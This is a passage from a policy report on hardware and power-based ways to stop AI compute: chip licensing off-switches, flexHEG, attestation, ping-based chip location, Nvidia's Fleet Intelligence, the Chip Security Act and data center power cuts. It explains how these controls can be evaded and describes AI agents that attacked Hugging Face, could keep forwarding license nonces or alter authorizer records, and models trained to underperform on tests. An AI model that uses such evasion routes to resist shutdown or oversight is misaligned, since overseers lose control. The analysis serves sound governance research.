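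Ansari considers the design in Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) the most detailed one for a hardware off-switch. The design spreads small circuits called security blocks across an accelerator. Each block does a simple job that the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing data left or right, but only while it has a usage allowance.

### From a random number to a stopped chip

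The licensing cycle has six steps:

1. The chip powers on with an allowance of zero in every block, so it cannot yet do useful work.
2. Each block generates a nonce, a random number meant for a single use. The chip collects the nonces, and its owner sends them to the authorizer, the body that approves the chip's use.
3. If the authorizer approves, it signs a license for each nonce with its private key.
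4. Each block checks that the signature is genuine and that the license matches its nonce. If so, it adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Every operation that the block performs subtracts one from the allowance.
6. At zero, the block stops doing its job, and the chip's calculations fail until a new license arrives.

The signature depends on a pair of keys. Only the holder of the private key can sign, while anyone with the public key can check the result. The blocks contain only the public key, so an owner who takes a chip apart finds no secret that would help forge a license. The software that carries nonces and licenses does not have to be trustworthy, because a license altered in transit will fail the check.

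Petrie uses a deadman's switch, like the pedal a train driver has to keep pressed. The chip stops unless it keeps receiving licenses, so the authorizer never has to send an "off" signal, which might not reach a chip in an unknown building with no internet connection and walls that block radio. If the owner cuts the connection to avoid such a signal, the licenses stop arriving too, and the chip stops.

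An old license is useless because the block has since generated a new nonce. Each nonce is 128 bits long, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ values. If a million chips had 1,000 blocks each, and every block used two licenses a day for five years, the authorizer would sign about 3.65 trillion licenses. The chance that a new nonce matched the nonce in any of those licenses would be about 1 in 10²⁶.

This protection fails if a faulty random number generator repeats itself. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness and giving some blocks no generator. Each of those blocks would make its nonces from its own identification number and a counter in permanent memory. Every license would use up one bit of that memory, so 2,000 bits would last five years of daily licenses.

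*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes an earlier design, intended for existing chips, that needs only new firmware, the low-level code that runs a device. Each license specifies a particular chip, a number of clock cycles and a serial number, and the chip accepts only serial numbers higher than the last one it used. The example license allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last a little over six days at 1.8 billion cycles a second, roughly an H100's speed.

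Because these licenses do not depend on a fresh nonce, an owner could save some and keep running the chip after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie proposes requiring attestation, a signed statement from the chip that it has used its earlier licenses, before it gets more. The newer design makes hoarding harder, but an owner could still request several licenses in a row and build up a large allowance, so the authorizer has to limit how much it signs in advance.

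### Why use thousands of blocks?

A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie allows up to 40,000 transistors for a whole block. An H100 has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of the chip's area. Design work is likely to be a greater burden than the added area, since engineers have to fit the blocks around everything else on the chip, and a faulty block could stop legitimate work.

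An attacker usually needs only one way into a computer system, and a chip with a single licensing circuit has this weakness. With thousands of licensing blocks, the attacker has to defeat them one after another without damaging the circuits they control. Petrie proposes putting the security transistors right beside those circuits, so that a slight error in altering one would ruin the other.

Suppose an attacker has a 99.9% chance of defeating a block without damage. If the attacker has to defeat 10,000 blocks and each attempt is independent, the chance of defeating them all without damage is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

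The attacker may not have to defeat every block. Petrie writes in one place that an attacker must get past all of them and in another that a majority would be enough. Chipmakers already sell large chips with some defective cores switched off, so an attacker might be able to avoid the locked areas and accept a slower chip. In the example above, the attacker would fail on about 10 blocks. If the chip could still work with 100 blocks locked, the attack would nearly always succeed. Petrie recommends auditing the chip's layout to make sure every data path passes through several blocks, but nobody has built and tested such a chip.

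The attempts also have to be independent, because one trick may defeat all 10,000 blocks if they share the same flaw (a common-mode failure). Petrie would therefore put several kinds of block on each chip. Some would use different signature methods, including ones meant to resist quantum computers, and others would use a secret key shared with the authorizer.

Some blocks would use no cryptography. Such a block might hold 10,000 secret bits that the authorizer also knows, and each nonce would select 50 that the license must contain. With monthly renewals and some restarts, about 100 licenses over five years would reveal at most half the bits. An attacker who had recorded them all would still have to guess about 25 of the 50 bits in the next license, which takes roughly 34 million tries, or about a year if the block accepts one try per second.

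### Slower chips, smaller clusters and agreed rules

A chip could slow down instead of stopping when its license runs out. In a scheme from RAND that Ansari describes, it falls to 1 percent of its computing performance. The report compares this to Intel On Demand, a product O'Gara and colleagues also cite, through which customers buy licenses to unlock features of a processor they already own. A slowed chip would let the owner save unfinished work and diagnose faults. But 100,000 slowed chips would still have the combined performance of 1,000 ordinary ones.

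The effect also depends on what the scheme slows down. An H100 can perform about 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its memory. When it generates text for a single user, it needs only about one operation per byte, because it uses each two-byte parameter for one multiplication and one addition. It therefore spends most of its time waiting for memory and uses about 0.3 percent of its peak arithmetic speed. Limiting only arithmetic to 1 percent of peak speed would cripple training but hardly slow this kind of text generation. A limit on running agents would also need to cover memory transfers, which O'Gara and colleagues note a license could govern.

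RAND also proposed the "fixed set", which allows high-speed links only between chips authorized for the same pod. This resembles the wiring limits in Scher and Thiergart's plan, but the chips enforce the limit themselves and shut down if they detect unauthorized changes. O'Gara and colleagues describe a more flexible version in which chips check each other's cryptographic identities and a regulator can raise or lower the number allowed to connect. An owner might get around either version by sending data through the ordinary processors that manage the chips, though this would slow training.

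A fixed set needs no license renewals, so a network fault cannot stop the chips and nobody can wrongly refuse a license. But it also provides no way to stop a model that fits inside one pod, because there is no license to withhold.

The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) proposed certified firmware that would check a chip's work against rules set by a multilateral decision-making process, such as limits on the type and size of computations. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) adds a separate "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and everything outside it. Both chips and their memory would sit in a sealed enclosure. If someone tampered with it, the device would erase its secret keys and could blow tiny fuses to disable the AI chip permanently.

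The guarantee processor could count the operations in a training run, require a license only for runs above a certain size, or check a chip's approximate location. Several processors could combine their counts, so a company could prove that a model had used less than an agreed amount of compute without revealing the exact figure. The chip's owner, a regulator or a group of states might have the power to set the rules. To keep the rules current, the processor could block any chip that had not installed an update in, say, three months.

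Some rules that a flexHEG chip could enforce would depend on the model's behavior. For example, the chip could halt training if a model scored too high on a test of dangerous capabilities. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that it is very hard to design tests that work when someone has trained the model to underperform. A rule based on the number of operations avoids this problem because the count doesn't depend on what the model has learned.

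Ansari finds that flexHEG's single enclosure is easier to harden than the embedded off-switch's thousands of exposed blocks, but that its guarantee processor is a single point of failure. This processor also has to handle all the data that enters or leaves the chip, and nobody has published an estimate of how much this would slow the chip down. For now, Ansari suggests adapting AI chips' existing performance counters for use where data center operators cooperate. These counters are the cheapest option but also the easiest to tamper with, so an international agreement would need something closer to flexHEG.

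### How long should a license last?

A shorter license stops a dangerous run sooner after the authorizer refuses to renew it, but it also makes legitimate work more likely to be interrupted if the connection to the authorizer fails. With a one-day license, a run could continue for up to a day after a refusal. If licenses lasted only an hour, a brief network fault at the moment of renewal could halt a legitimate training run, because thousands of chips have to work in step.

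An owner can protect against faults by renewing early. Suppose each license covers L hours of work and the chip adds a new one whenever it has B hours left. It can then survive any fault of up to B hours. Just after a renewal, however, it has B + L hours in hand, so it may run that long after a refusal. The table applies this to 100,000 H100s at 40 percent of their peak speed:

| License and reserve | Longest fault the chips can always survive | Longest run after a refusal | Calculation possible in that time |
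|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour, no reserve | None | 1 hour | 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 1 hour, 24 in reserve | 24 hours | 25 hours | 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 1 day, no reserve | None | 1 day | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 1 day, 3 in reserve | 3 days | 4 days | 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 30 days, no reserve | None | 30 days | 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

Chips that can keep running for a day without the authorizer can also run for at least a day after it refuses a license. Short licenses with a large reserve come closest to that one-day minimum. A 30-day license is far too long to stop a training run, since it would allow a run of 10²⁶ FLOP to finish.

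For agents, even a day may be too long. The agents that attacked Hugging Face gained administrator-level access in less than 13 hours.

Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup if the network fails. The monthly licenses for blocks without cryptography would not normally delay a stop, because the other blocks' licenses would expire first. The monthly licenses would matter if an attacker had broken the cryptography in the other blocks.

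These times assume that the chips work constantly. The allowance counts operations, so a one-day license lasts two days at half speed, and an idle chip keeps its remaining allowance as long as its power stays on. When the power goes off, the allowance returns to zero, so anyone who can briefly cut the electricity can make a refusal take effect immediately. But after every power failure, the owner needs a full set of new licenses before work can resume.

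Renewing licenses often also sends out more data, which Petrie recognizes as a concern for data centers with an air gap. The design sends out about 10 kilobytes of nonces. If that is the amount for one chip, 100,000 chips would send 1 gigabyte at each renewal, or 24 gigabytes a day with hourly licenses. This is more than twice the limit of 10 gigabytes a day in the earlier example of protecting a model's weights. Nonces look random, so a monitor could not distinguish them from encrypted stolen data. But if a thief replaced the nonces with stolen data, the licenses that came back would not work, and the chips would soon stop.

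### Who holds the keys?

Whoever holds the private keys decides which chips can run. Petrie leaves open who should hold them, mentioning domestic regulators and countries in an international agreement as possibilities. CNAS suggests that either the manufacturer or a regulator could renew the licenses. In the 2024 paper, Petrie argued against letting chipmakers decide, because they might approve a license to avoid bad publicity, though they could distribute licenses signed by a regulator.

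A thief with the private key could sign as many licenses as they liked. Every block that relied on the key would accept the forgeries, so having thousands of blocks would not help. Petrie proposes keeping keys in specialized tamper-resistant devices, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to sign each license.

Batches only limit how many chips a stolen private key affects. Petrie's design builds the public key permanently into the chip's circuits so that nobody can change it, by mistake or on purpose. The authorizer therefore couldn't replace it after a theft, and every chip in the batch would accept forged licenses for the rest of its life. In the firmware design, an update could replace the public key, but anyone who stole the manufacturer's firmware-signing key could install a version without licensing.

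The keys would also be in constant use. A million chips with 1,000 blocks each, renewed twice a day, would need about 23,000 signatures per second, so an authorizer could not keep the keys in a vault and take them out only occasionally.

Requiring several signatures makes theft harder, but it also determines how many parties it takes to stop the chips. Suppose nine regulators each hold a key and a license needs six signatures. A thief has to steal six keys, and any four regulators can stop the chips by refusing to sign. If all nine had to sign, a thief would need all nine keys, but any one regulator could stop the chips. If one signature were enough, a thief would need only one key, and stopping the chips would require all nine regulators to refuse to sign.

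If an attacker or an accident destroyed every copy of the keys, the chips would never run again. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in different parts of the world, although each backup is another copy that someone could steal. If a license required signatures from six of nine keys, the chips could still run after three keys were lost completely.

A government might also refuse licenses for the wrong reasons, such as punishing a rival or a company that had criticized it. Ansari regards this as the main objection to remotely disabling chips, because many states would not accept one party having that power over them. The usual reply is to require several independent countries to agree before anyone can disable a chip, but Ansari finds that nobody has worked this out in detail. Requiring six signatures out of nine would give some protection, because one hostile regulator could not stop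 the chips, but a country that held only one key might still worry about how the other eight would be used.

The delay before a refusal takes effect also protects the owner, who can use the time to appeal. A stock of unused licenses would protect the owner too, but Petrie's firmware design treats stockpiling as an attack. Petrie and colleagues propose that flexHEG irrevocably allow some workloads. This would reassure owners, but the authorizer could not stop those workloads if they later proved dangerous.

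### Tampering by states

Most security features on today's chips protect the owner from outsiders, but licensing has to work against the owner, who has physical access to the chip and as much time as needed. CNAS distinguishes three situations, in which attackers will not spend much, will spend a lot but want to avoid discovery, or do not care who finds out. A state that has decided to leave an agreement may be in the third situation.

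A state could probably bypass firmware licensing. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) warns that a well-timed disturbance of a chip's voltage can make it accept firmware it should reject. Embedded blocks would require thousands of such attacks on every chip, and Petrie proposes varying the timing of the blocks' checks so that one disturbance could not affect them all. The smallest features on recent chips are also too fine for the most common tools used to edit finished circuits. But O'Gara and colleagues note that these tools are getting cheaper, and a state could afford the best ones.

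States could also tamper with the chips before they leave the factory. Petrie proposes taking apart a random sample and comparing the circuits with the approved design. If one chip in 100 had been altered, a sample of 300 would include at least one altered chip about 95 percent of the time. Inspectors might still miss the alteration because, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, the complexity that makes a modern chip hard to attack also makes it hard to check for hidden changes.

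Ansari argues that it may be enough for these mechanisms to be tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof, so that inspectors can see if someone has interfered. IAEA inspectors similarly verify that a country has not diverted nuclear material. The risk of detection would deter a state that wanted to cheat in secret. Petrie and Aarne agree that evidence of tampering is enough for checking claims about past work, but they want the chip to disable itself if the aim is to prevent future work. Otherwise, a state that cheated openly would still have working chips. However, the sealed enclosure makes repairs harder, and with thousands of chips, even a low rate of false alarms could interrupt training.

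### The years before new chips replace old ones

An off-switch in the circuits does not affect chips made without one. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a manufacturer would need one to four years to add new hardware to all its leading designs. Older chips would then remain useful for the most advanced AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The full transition would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, so a manufacturer that began in late 2026 would finish between 2030 and 2034. CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading companies could make the necessary security hardware in 18 months to four years.

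Even then, the old chips would still work. They might be too slow or too few to train a leading model, but running an existing model takes far fewer chips.

Licensing by firmware is the fastest way to cover chips already in use. Petrie estimated in 2024 that it could be ready within a year, because public documents suggested that the H100 already had the main security features required. But owners would have to install the update. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of permission to buy more chips, but neither would persuade someone who had smuggled the chips.

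Petrie and Aarne also consider adding hardware to existing chips. They favor replacing the network card, so that data could reach other machines only through the guarantee processor. This could be quicker and would need less help from the chip's designer, but an attacker might find it easier to separate the added part from the chip. Cost also affects the timetable. They guess roughly that an acceptable increase in cost would be 1 to 2 percent in ordinary circumstances, 5 percent if regulations required it, and 20 percent with high-level political support.

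### Whom does a license restrain?

The assumed adversary in all these designs is a person or organization. CNAS uses "adversary" to mean anyone who tries to get around the mechanism, such as a company evading regulations. Petrie's main example is a secret project with $1 billion and hardware expertise that aims to unlock more than 10,000 chips.

Licensing could also restrain a model whose weights someone had copied to stolen or smuggled chips, because those chips would stop when their allowance ran out. But a misbehaving model is more likely to be running on chips that their owner can lawfully use. A security block checks a signature and has no information about what the chip is calculating. If the chips running the agents that attacked Hugging Face had needed licenses, OpenAI would presumably have had valid ones, and the attack could still have happened.

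An agent cannot rewire a chip through software or forge a signature without the private key, but it would not need to do either while renewals continued. An owner would probably automate most of the renewal process, and agents with administrator control of a cluster could keep forwarding nonces. They might also be able to alter the records that an authorizer uses to decide whether to renew.

A license can stop such a model only if someone learns what it is doing and refuses the next renewal. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until nine days after the break-in began. An authorizer issuing hourly licenses would have renewed them more than 200 times by then.

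## Which chip-level controls exist today?

No major AI accelerator on sale today needs a regulator's license to run. Some chips on the market can prove their identity and show which firmware they run, and Nvidia offers software that reports where its chips are. An outsider can use these features to track chips, but not to stop them from running.

Governments want to keep track of chips mainly because of smuggling. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but officials cannot reliably tell who holds a chip once it has left the country, according to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024). In one reported case, a smuggler used a Malaysian shell company to order 2,400 AI chips through a reseller. To deceive inspectors, the smuggler first had the chips set up in a data center in Malaysia, and only later sent them on to China.

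### Attestation and confidential computing

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the software it runs. Ansari describes how it works on Nvidia's H100. The manufacturer fuses secret keys into the chip at the factory. When the chip starts up, it runs only firmware with a valid signature. It can then compute a hash of that firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code, and sign the result. A verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one expected for approved firmware.

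Passing the check shows that the chip is genuine and its firmware is intact, but not what the chip is computing.

Attestation would help against some kinds of smuggling. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reports that US prosecutors, in a case filed in March 2026, allege that smugglers showed inspectors replica servers. A replica has no Nvidia key, so it could not sign a valid answer. But the 2,400 chips in Malaysia were real and would have passed attestation on the day of the inspection.

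Confidential computing uses attestation to protect computation on someone else's machine. The hardware sets aside a trusted execution environment, an area that the operating system, the hypervisor and even the machine's owner cannot read. A cloud customer checks the attestation, then sends encrypted data that only this environment can decrypt.

A regulator could use the same feature to check a developer's claims. For example, a developer might prove that it had run a particular safety test on a model, or that a training run had stayed under a compute threshold, without revealing the model's weights. Ansari rates this use as still needing research. One reason is that confidential computing on accelerators, according to older sources, works on only one chip at a time, while a large training run uses thousands. Nvidia had said it would add support for several chips, so this limit may not apply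 to its newest products.

In 2025 and 2026, researchers published physical attacks showing that these protections assume nobody hostile has access to the server's hardware. That may be a fair assumption for a customer who rents from a well-known cloud company, but it doesn't work for a government looking for smuggled chips, because the suspect has the server and can work on it in private. Ansari cites RAND's finding that the H100's security features, which Nvidia designed for shared cloud computers, do not protect the chip's operation from physical attack.

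An AI agent is in a weaker position than a smuggler because it cannot physically open the server. With administrator control, it could stop a chip's attestations from reaching the verifier, but it would need the chip's key or a firmware flaw to forge one.

### Finding a chip by signal delay

Real chips can move after an inspection, so a verifier also needs to know where they are. One method is to send the chip a random number, have the chip sign it and send it back, and time the exchange. This is often called a ping. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so

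maximum distance = round-trip time ÷ 2 × 200 km per millisecond.

If the answer arrives after 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 km of the server. The true distance is usually shorter, because cables do not run in straight lines and the chip needs time to sign its answer. For example, if a chip at the end of 150 km of cable takes 1 millisecond to process the request, the answer arrives after 2.5 milliseconds, and the verifier can conclude only that the chip is within 250 km.

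An owner can add delay to make a chip seem farther from the server than it is, but cannot remove delay to make it seem nearer. This suits export controls, where the owner must show that a chip is still close to its approved location. For example, if a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 km away. It cannot be on the Chinese island of Hainan, almost 2,000 km from Singapore, or on the Chinese mainland, which is farther still.

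The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a chip would have to answer a server there within about 1.5 milliseconds, including signing time, to show that it is not in China. Radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond. A verifier who suspects a special radio link should therefore use this higher speed, at which a 2-millisecond answer could come from 300 km away.

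The delay locates the key that signed the answer, not necessarily the chip. If someone extracted a chip's key, another device near the server could answer for the chip. One successful physical attack could therefore defeat both the location check and attestation (a common-mode failure).

The checks should be cheap. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. But a chip cannot respond to a ping if it is behind an air gap or a smuggler has unplugged it. A missing response is useful evidence only if someone has a record of which chips should be responding and investigates those that do not.

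### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The main product of this kind is Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia introduced in December 2025 and made generally available in May 2026. A customer installs a small program on each server. According to Nvidia, it reads data such as the chips' temperature, power use, faults and workload levels, and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The program can't change the server's settings, and its source code is public, so customers can check what it collects.

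Once a day, or on request, the service also runs an attestation check. The program collects signed measurements from each chip. A separate Nvidia service then compares them with the values recorded when Nvidia built the firmware and returns a pass or a fail.

These checks work only on the two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Fleet Intelligence monitors the older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, but without attestation. Reports about those chips therefore depend on software running on a server the owner controls.

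It is less clear how the service establishes location. In December 2025 an Nvidia official said the software could estimate a chip's position from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT World. Nvidia's technical description from May 2026 mentions only that customers can view machines grouped by physical or cloud location. If customers supply those locations themselves, the records are much weaker evidence than a measured delay.

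Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence began as a voluntary tool for managing data centers. In early November 2026, Nvidia started requiring it of Southeast Asian cloud companies that wanted to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. At that point, Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer.

On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud providers outside the United States that specialize in AI computing to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. When the US Commerce Department audits these providers, they will use the tool to show which chips they have and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia also plans to visit customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new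 strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for companies that refuse. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that the company gave no start date and did not explain how it would verify location during audits.

Nvidia says the software already covers more than 100,000 data center processors. This shows that it works at a large scale, but not how well it detects smuggling, because most of the customers using it presumably had no reason to hide their chips.

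A location check also doesn't identify who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent computing time in a Malaysian data center, and every chip there would pass the check. The Commerce Department introduced separate rules on remote access in November 2026.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require this kind of tracking. US House members introduced it in May 2025, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported that the bill had changed little in the negotiations. The final text was not yet public, and both chambers still had to pass the package.

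The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced AI chips. The mechanism must make it possible to reliably verify whether a chip has been illegally diverted. The bill doesn't specify a method, but the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possibilities. A legal attestation is a company's formal declaration, not a chip's signed statement, so it would depend on the company's honesty. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to a Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

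The bill's effect therefore depends largely on which method the department chooses. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill describes audits as "periodic" but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, so an owner with enough warning could remove evidence before the auditors arrived. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the Malaysian case shows why the timing of inspections matters. However, the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, points out that audits, unlike pings, allow companies to keep chips offline.

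CBO expects the work to require the equivalent of ten extra full-time employees and cost $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Ten people could process declarations and license applications but not personally inspect many data centers around the world.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist and a cosponsor of the bill, says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for confirmation, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Center for AI Safety says that working prototypes already run on H100s. It criticizes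 trade groups for demanding proof at a global scale before the rule takes effect, since only wide deployment could supply it.

A prototype and a fleet of 100,000 chips provide good evidence that software can collect the data if the owner cooperates. Neither was tested against an owner who has months to tamper with a server.

The act would help officials find chips if tracking works, but it would not let anyone switch off a chip that had reached the wrong country, as the Argentine news site Infobae points out. Foster's original plan, which he described to Reuters in May 2025, would also have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up. He now plans to introduce a separate bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a license before connecting, an idea related to offline licensing.

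Records of where chips are could still help officials find the hardware an escaped AI system is running on. But the Chip Security Act covers exported chips, so it would not create such records for data centers in the United States.

### Does tracking need a back door?

China's top cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give the United States a back door into secure systems, meaning a hidden way in that the owners do not control. Nvidia denies this. When it presented its monitoring software, the company said its chips had no remote shutdown and no built-in physical trackers.

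Nvidia also opposes adding such a shutdown. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that back doors and kill switches would damage trust in American technology and give hackers a permanent weakness to exploit. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, since foreign customers may avoid chips that the US government could disable. But the security risk is real, as it is with stolen licensing keys.

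A well-known American precedent is the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency developed in the 1990s to encrypt communications. It had a back door that let officials read private data. CNAS agrees that the chip was a bad design, but argues that well-designed mechanisms need neither back doors nor secret monitoring. It contrasts the chip with the security module in iPhones, which blocks unauthorized software while protecting the user's data.

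CNAS's argument is convincing for a location ping. The chip only has to sign a number and return it. The server measures how long this takes, which gives the chip's maximum distance but not its precise address or any information about its work. The exchange doesn't require the chip to accept an outside command.

The argument is weaker for a full monitoring service like Fleet Intelligence, which also sends Nvidia data on power use and activity. Classifiers can use such data to recognize AI training. Customers can read the program's code, but they must also trust the firmware updates that Nvidia signs. A future update could in principle add a function that today's chips lack.

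Tracking would also become remote control if a failed check had automatic consequences. Ansari describes a proposal for "region locking", which would disable a chip if it could not verify its location. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location data could make it possible to deactivate chips in restricted countries. Whoever ran such a system would have the power that both Beijing and Nvidia object to, and a network failure could interrupt lawful work, as it could with short licenses.

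### What is ready, and what is still a proposal?

Ansari's paper, published in April 2026, sorts 20 mechanisms by purpose. Seven monitor the use of computing power, six verify claims about it, and seven enforce rules. Each gets a rating for technical readiness, and some get two because one version is further along than another:

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud companies' records, power monitoring, physical inspection, export controls |
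| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Location by signal delay, chip registries, attestation using current commercial features |
| Requires research and development | Plausible, but no working prototype | Tamper-resistant counting of operations, proof of how a developer trained a model, off-switches in the chip |
| Speculative | An idea with no clear way to build it | Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval, limits on networking built into chips |

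All the examples in the first row work outside the chip. The mechanisms that would be most useful for verifying an international treaty are mostly in the third row. Ansari warns that governments may have limited time to develop these mechanisms. A few companies, chiefly TSMC, Samsung and Intel, make almost all the most advanced chips, so rules for those companies would cover most of the supply. This would no longer be true if China built a competitive industry of its own.

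Ansari based the ratings on a review of published work, not on tests, and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. The rating for locating chips by signal delay may already be too low, since Nvidia had privately demonstrated a version by December 2025.

Ansari's case for chips that only reveal tampering depends on who is attacking. A company trying to avoid a fee or a reporting rule will mostly look for weaknesses in software, and existing features such as signed firmware can make cheating cost more than compliance. A well-funded criminal group could also attack some chips physically. A state could defeat almost any chip in a specialized laboratory, but doing this to thousands of chips one by one would be impractical. The greater danger from a state is a hidden change during design or manufacturing that affects a whole production run.

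Evidence of tampering is most useful in a declared data center, where inspectors can compare the hardware with a registry and open a sample of it. A smuggled chip in an undeclared building may show the same evidence, but inspectors can't examine the chip until they find the building.

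## Can an AI system be stopped by cutting its power?

Cutting the power stops a model at one site, because accelerators stop calculating almost as soon as their supply fails. They also lose the copy of the model's weights in their working memory. The copy on disk survives, so the model can run again once someone restores the power and reloads it.

Even that much is hard to do from outside, because engineers design data centers to keep running when the grid fails.

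### From the grid to the rack

A large data center takes its electricity from a high-voltage transmission line. Transformers at a substation lower the voltage, and switchgear (heavy switches and circuit breakers) divides the supply among the buildings. Inside, the current passes through an uninterruptible power supply, or UPS, which contains batteries. It then goes through distribution panels to the server racks, where power units convert it to the low voltage that chips use.

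If the grid fails, several backups take over. occamedge's *Dark Gigawatts* lists them from fastest to slowest. Storage inside the newest servers responds within milliseconds, and the UPS follows in under a second. The UPS batteries usually last only a few minutes, which gives diesel generators time to start. The generators can run for as long as they have fuel. A site drawing 100 megawatts would burn about 27,000 liters of diesel an hour, most of a tanker truckload. Operators commonly store enough for a day or two and arrange deliveries for longer outages.

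The effect of a cut therefore depends on where someone makes it:

| Where someone cuts the supply | What happens to the chips | What else that person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The grid connection | They keep running on batteries, then on generators | Stop the generators or their fuel |
| The generators, after the grid has failed | They stop within minutes, when the batteries run down | Nothing |
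| One of two feeds to a rack | They keep running on the other feed | Cut the second feed |
| All the breakers for one rack | That rack stops almost at once | Find out which racks run the model |
| The cooling pumps | They overheat, slow down and switch themselves off | Keep backup pumps from starting |
| A room's emergency power-off | Every server in the room stops almost at once | Repeat it in every other room that runs the model |

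An emergency power-off is often a covered red button beside an exit. It disconnects a room's servers from the grid, generators and batteries at once, and usually stops the air conditioning too. It is meant to protect firefighters and staff from live equipment. In the United States, the National Electrical Code requires this kind of disconnect only in computer rooms that use a special, more flexible set of wiring rules. Many operators follow the ordinary rules instead and leave the button out, partly because accidental presses have caused expensive outages.

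Where the button exists, it does not depend on the model's behavior, and if its circuit is hardwired, nobody can disable it from a computer. Many data centers also have breakers that staff can operate over a network. These are more convenient, but an agent that obtained the right credentials might be able to switch the power back on.

Companies usually run a popular model in several data centers, and if one loses power, software sends users' requests to the others. Cutting power to one data center may therefore only slow the service. Training is easier to interrupt. A training run saves its progress regularly and can resume later, so some operators give training clusters less backup power than they give customer services.

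### Backup power in practice

Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, has had several such outages. In February 2025, about 40 data centers there switched to backup generators after a fault on a high-voltage line, according to the investment blog awesomecapital (2026). Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages* describes a substation fire in Loudoun County in the summer of 2025, after which the data centers served by the substation ran on backup power for several days.

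Nobody was trying to stop the computers in these cases, but the equipment responds the same way whatever the reason for the cut. If an official persuaded a utility to disconnect a data center, its backup generators would probably start.

Disconnecting many sites at once could also damage the grid, which must constantly balance supply and demand. The Virginia data centers that disconnected in February 2025, and about 70 that disconnected after another fault in July 2024, removed less than 2 gigawatts of demand each time. The grid operator could manage those losses, but officials warned that larger ones might destabilize the system.

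US officials can already move data centers off the grid. Spotlight PA (2026) reported in July that the Energy Department had issued six emergency authorizations since May for PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the surrounding region. Another order covered a grid operator whose territory stretches from Montana to Louisiana. Under these orders, grid operators can make data centers use their own generators during heat waves. This frees up electricity for other customers, but the computers keep running, so the orders don't provide a way to shut them down.

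Cutting off utility power would be even less useful at sites that generate most of their own. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count by the research firm Cleanview, which found 59 data centers with plans to produce electricity on site using gas turbines, generators or fuel cells. Together they would have about 90 gigawatts of capacity, an average of about 1.5 gigawatts each. Many may never open, since local opposition and doubts about reliability have already slowed some of the plans. But Anthropic is putting $3.4 billion into on-site gas turbines, according to TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*.

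At a site that generates its own power, the utility may have little or nothing to disconnect. A pipeline company could cut off the gas, but some turbines can also burn stored liquid fuel. On-site generation could make shutting down simpler for an operator that wants to, because its own staff control the whole supply.

### The Brown University scenario

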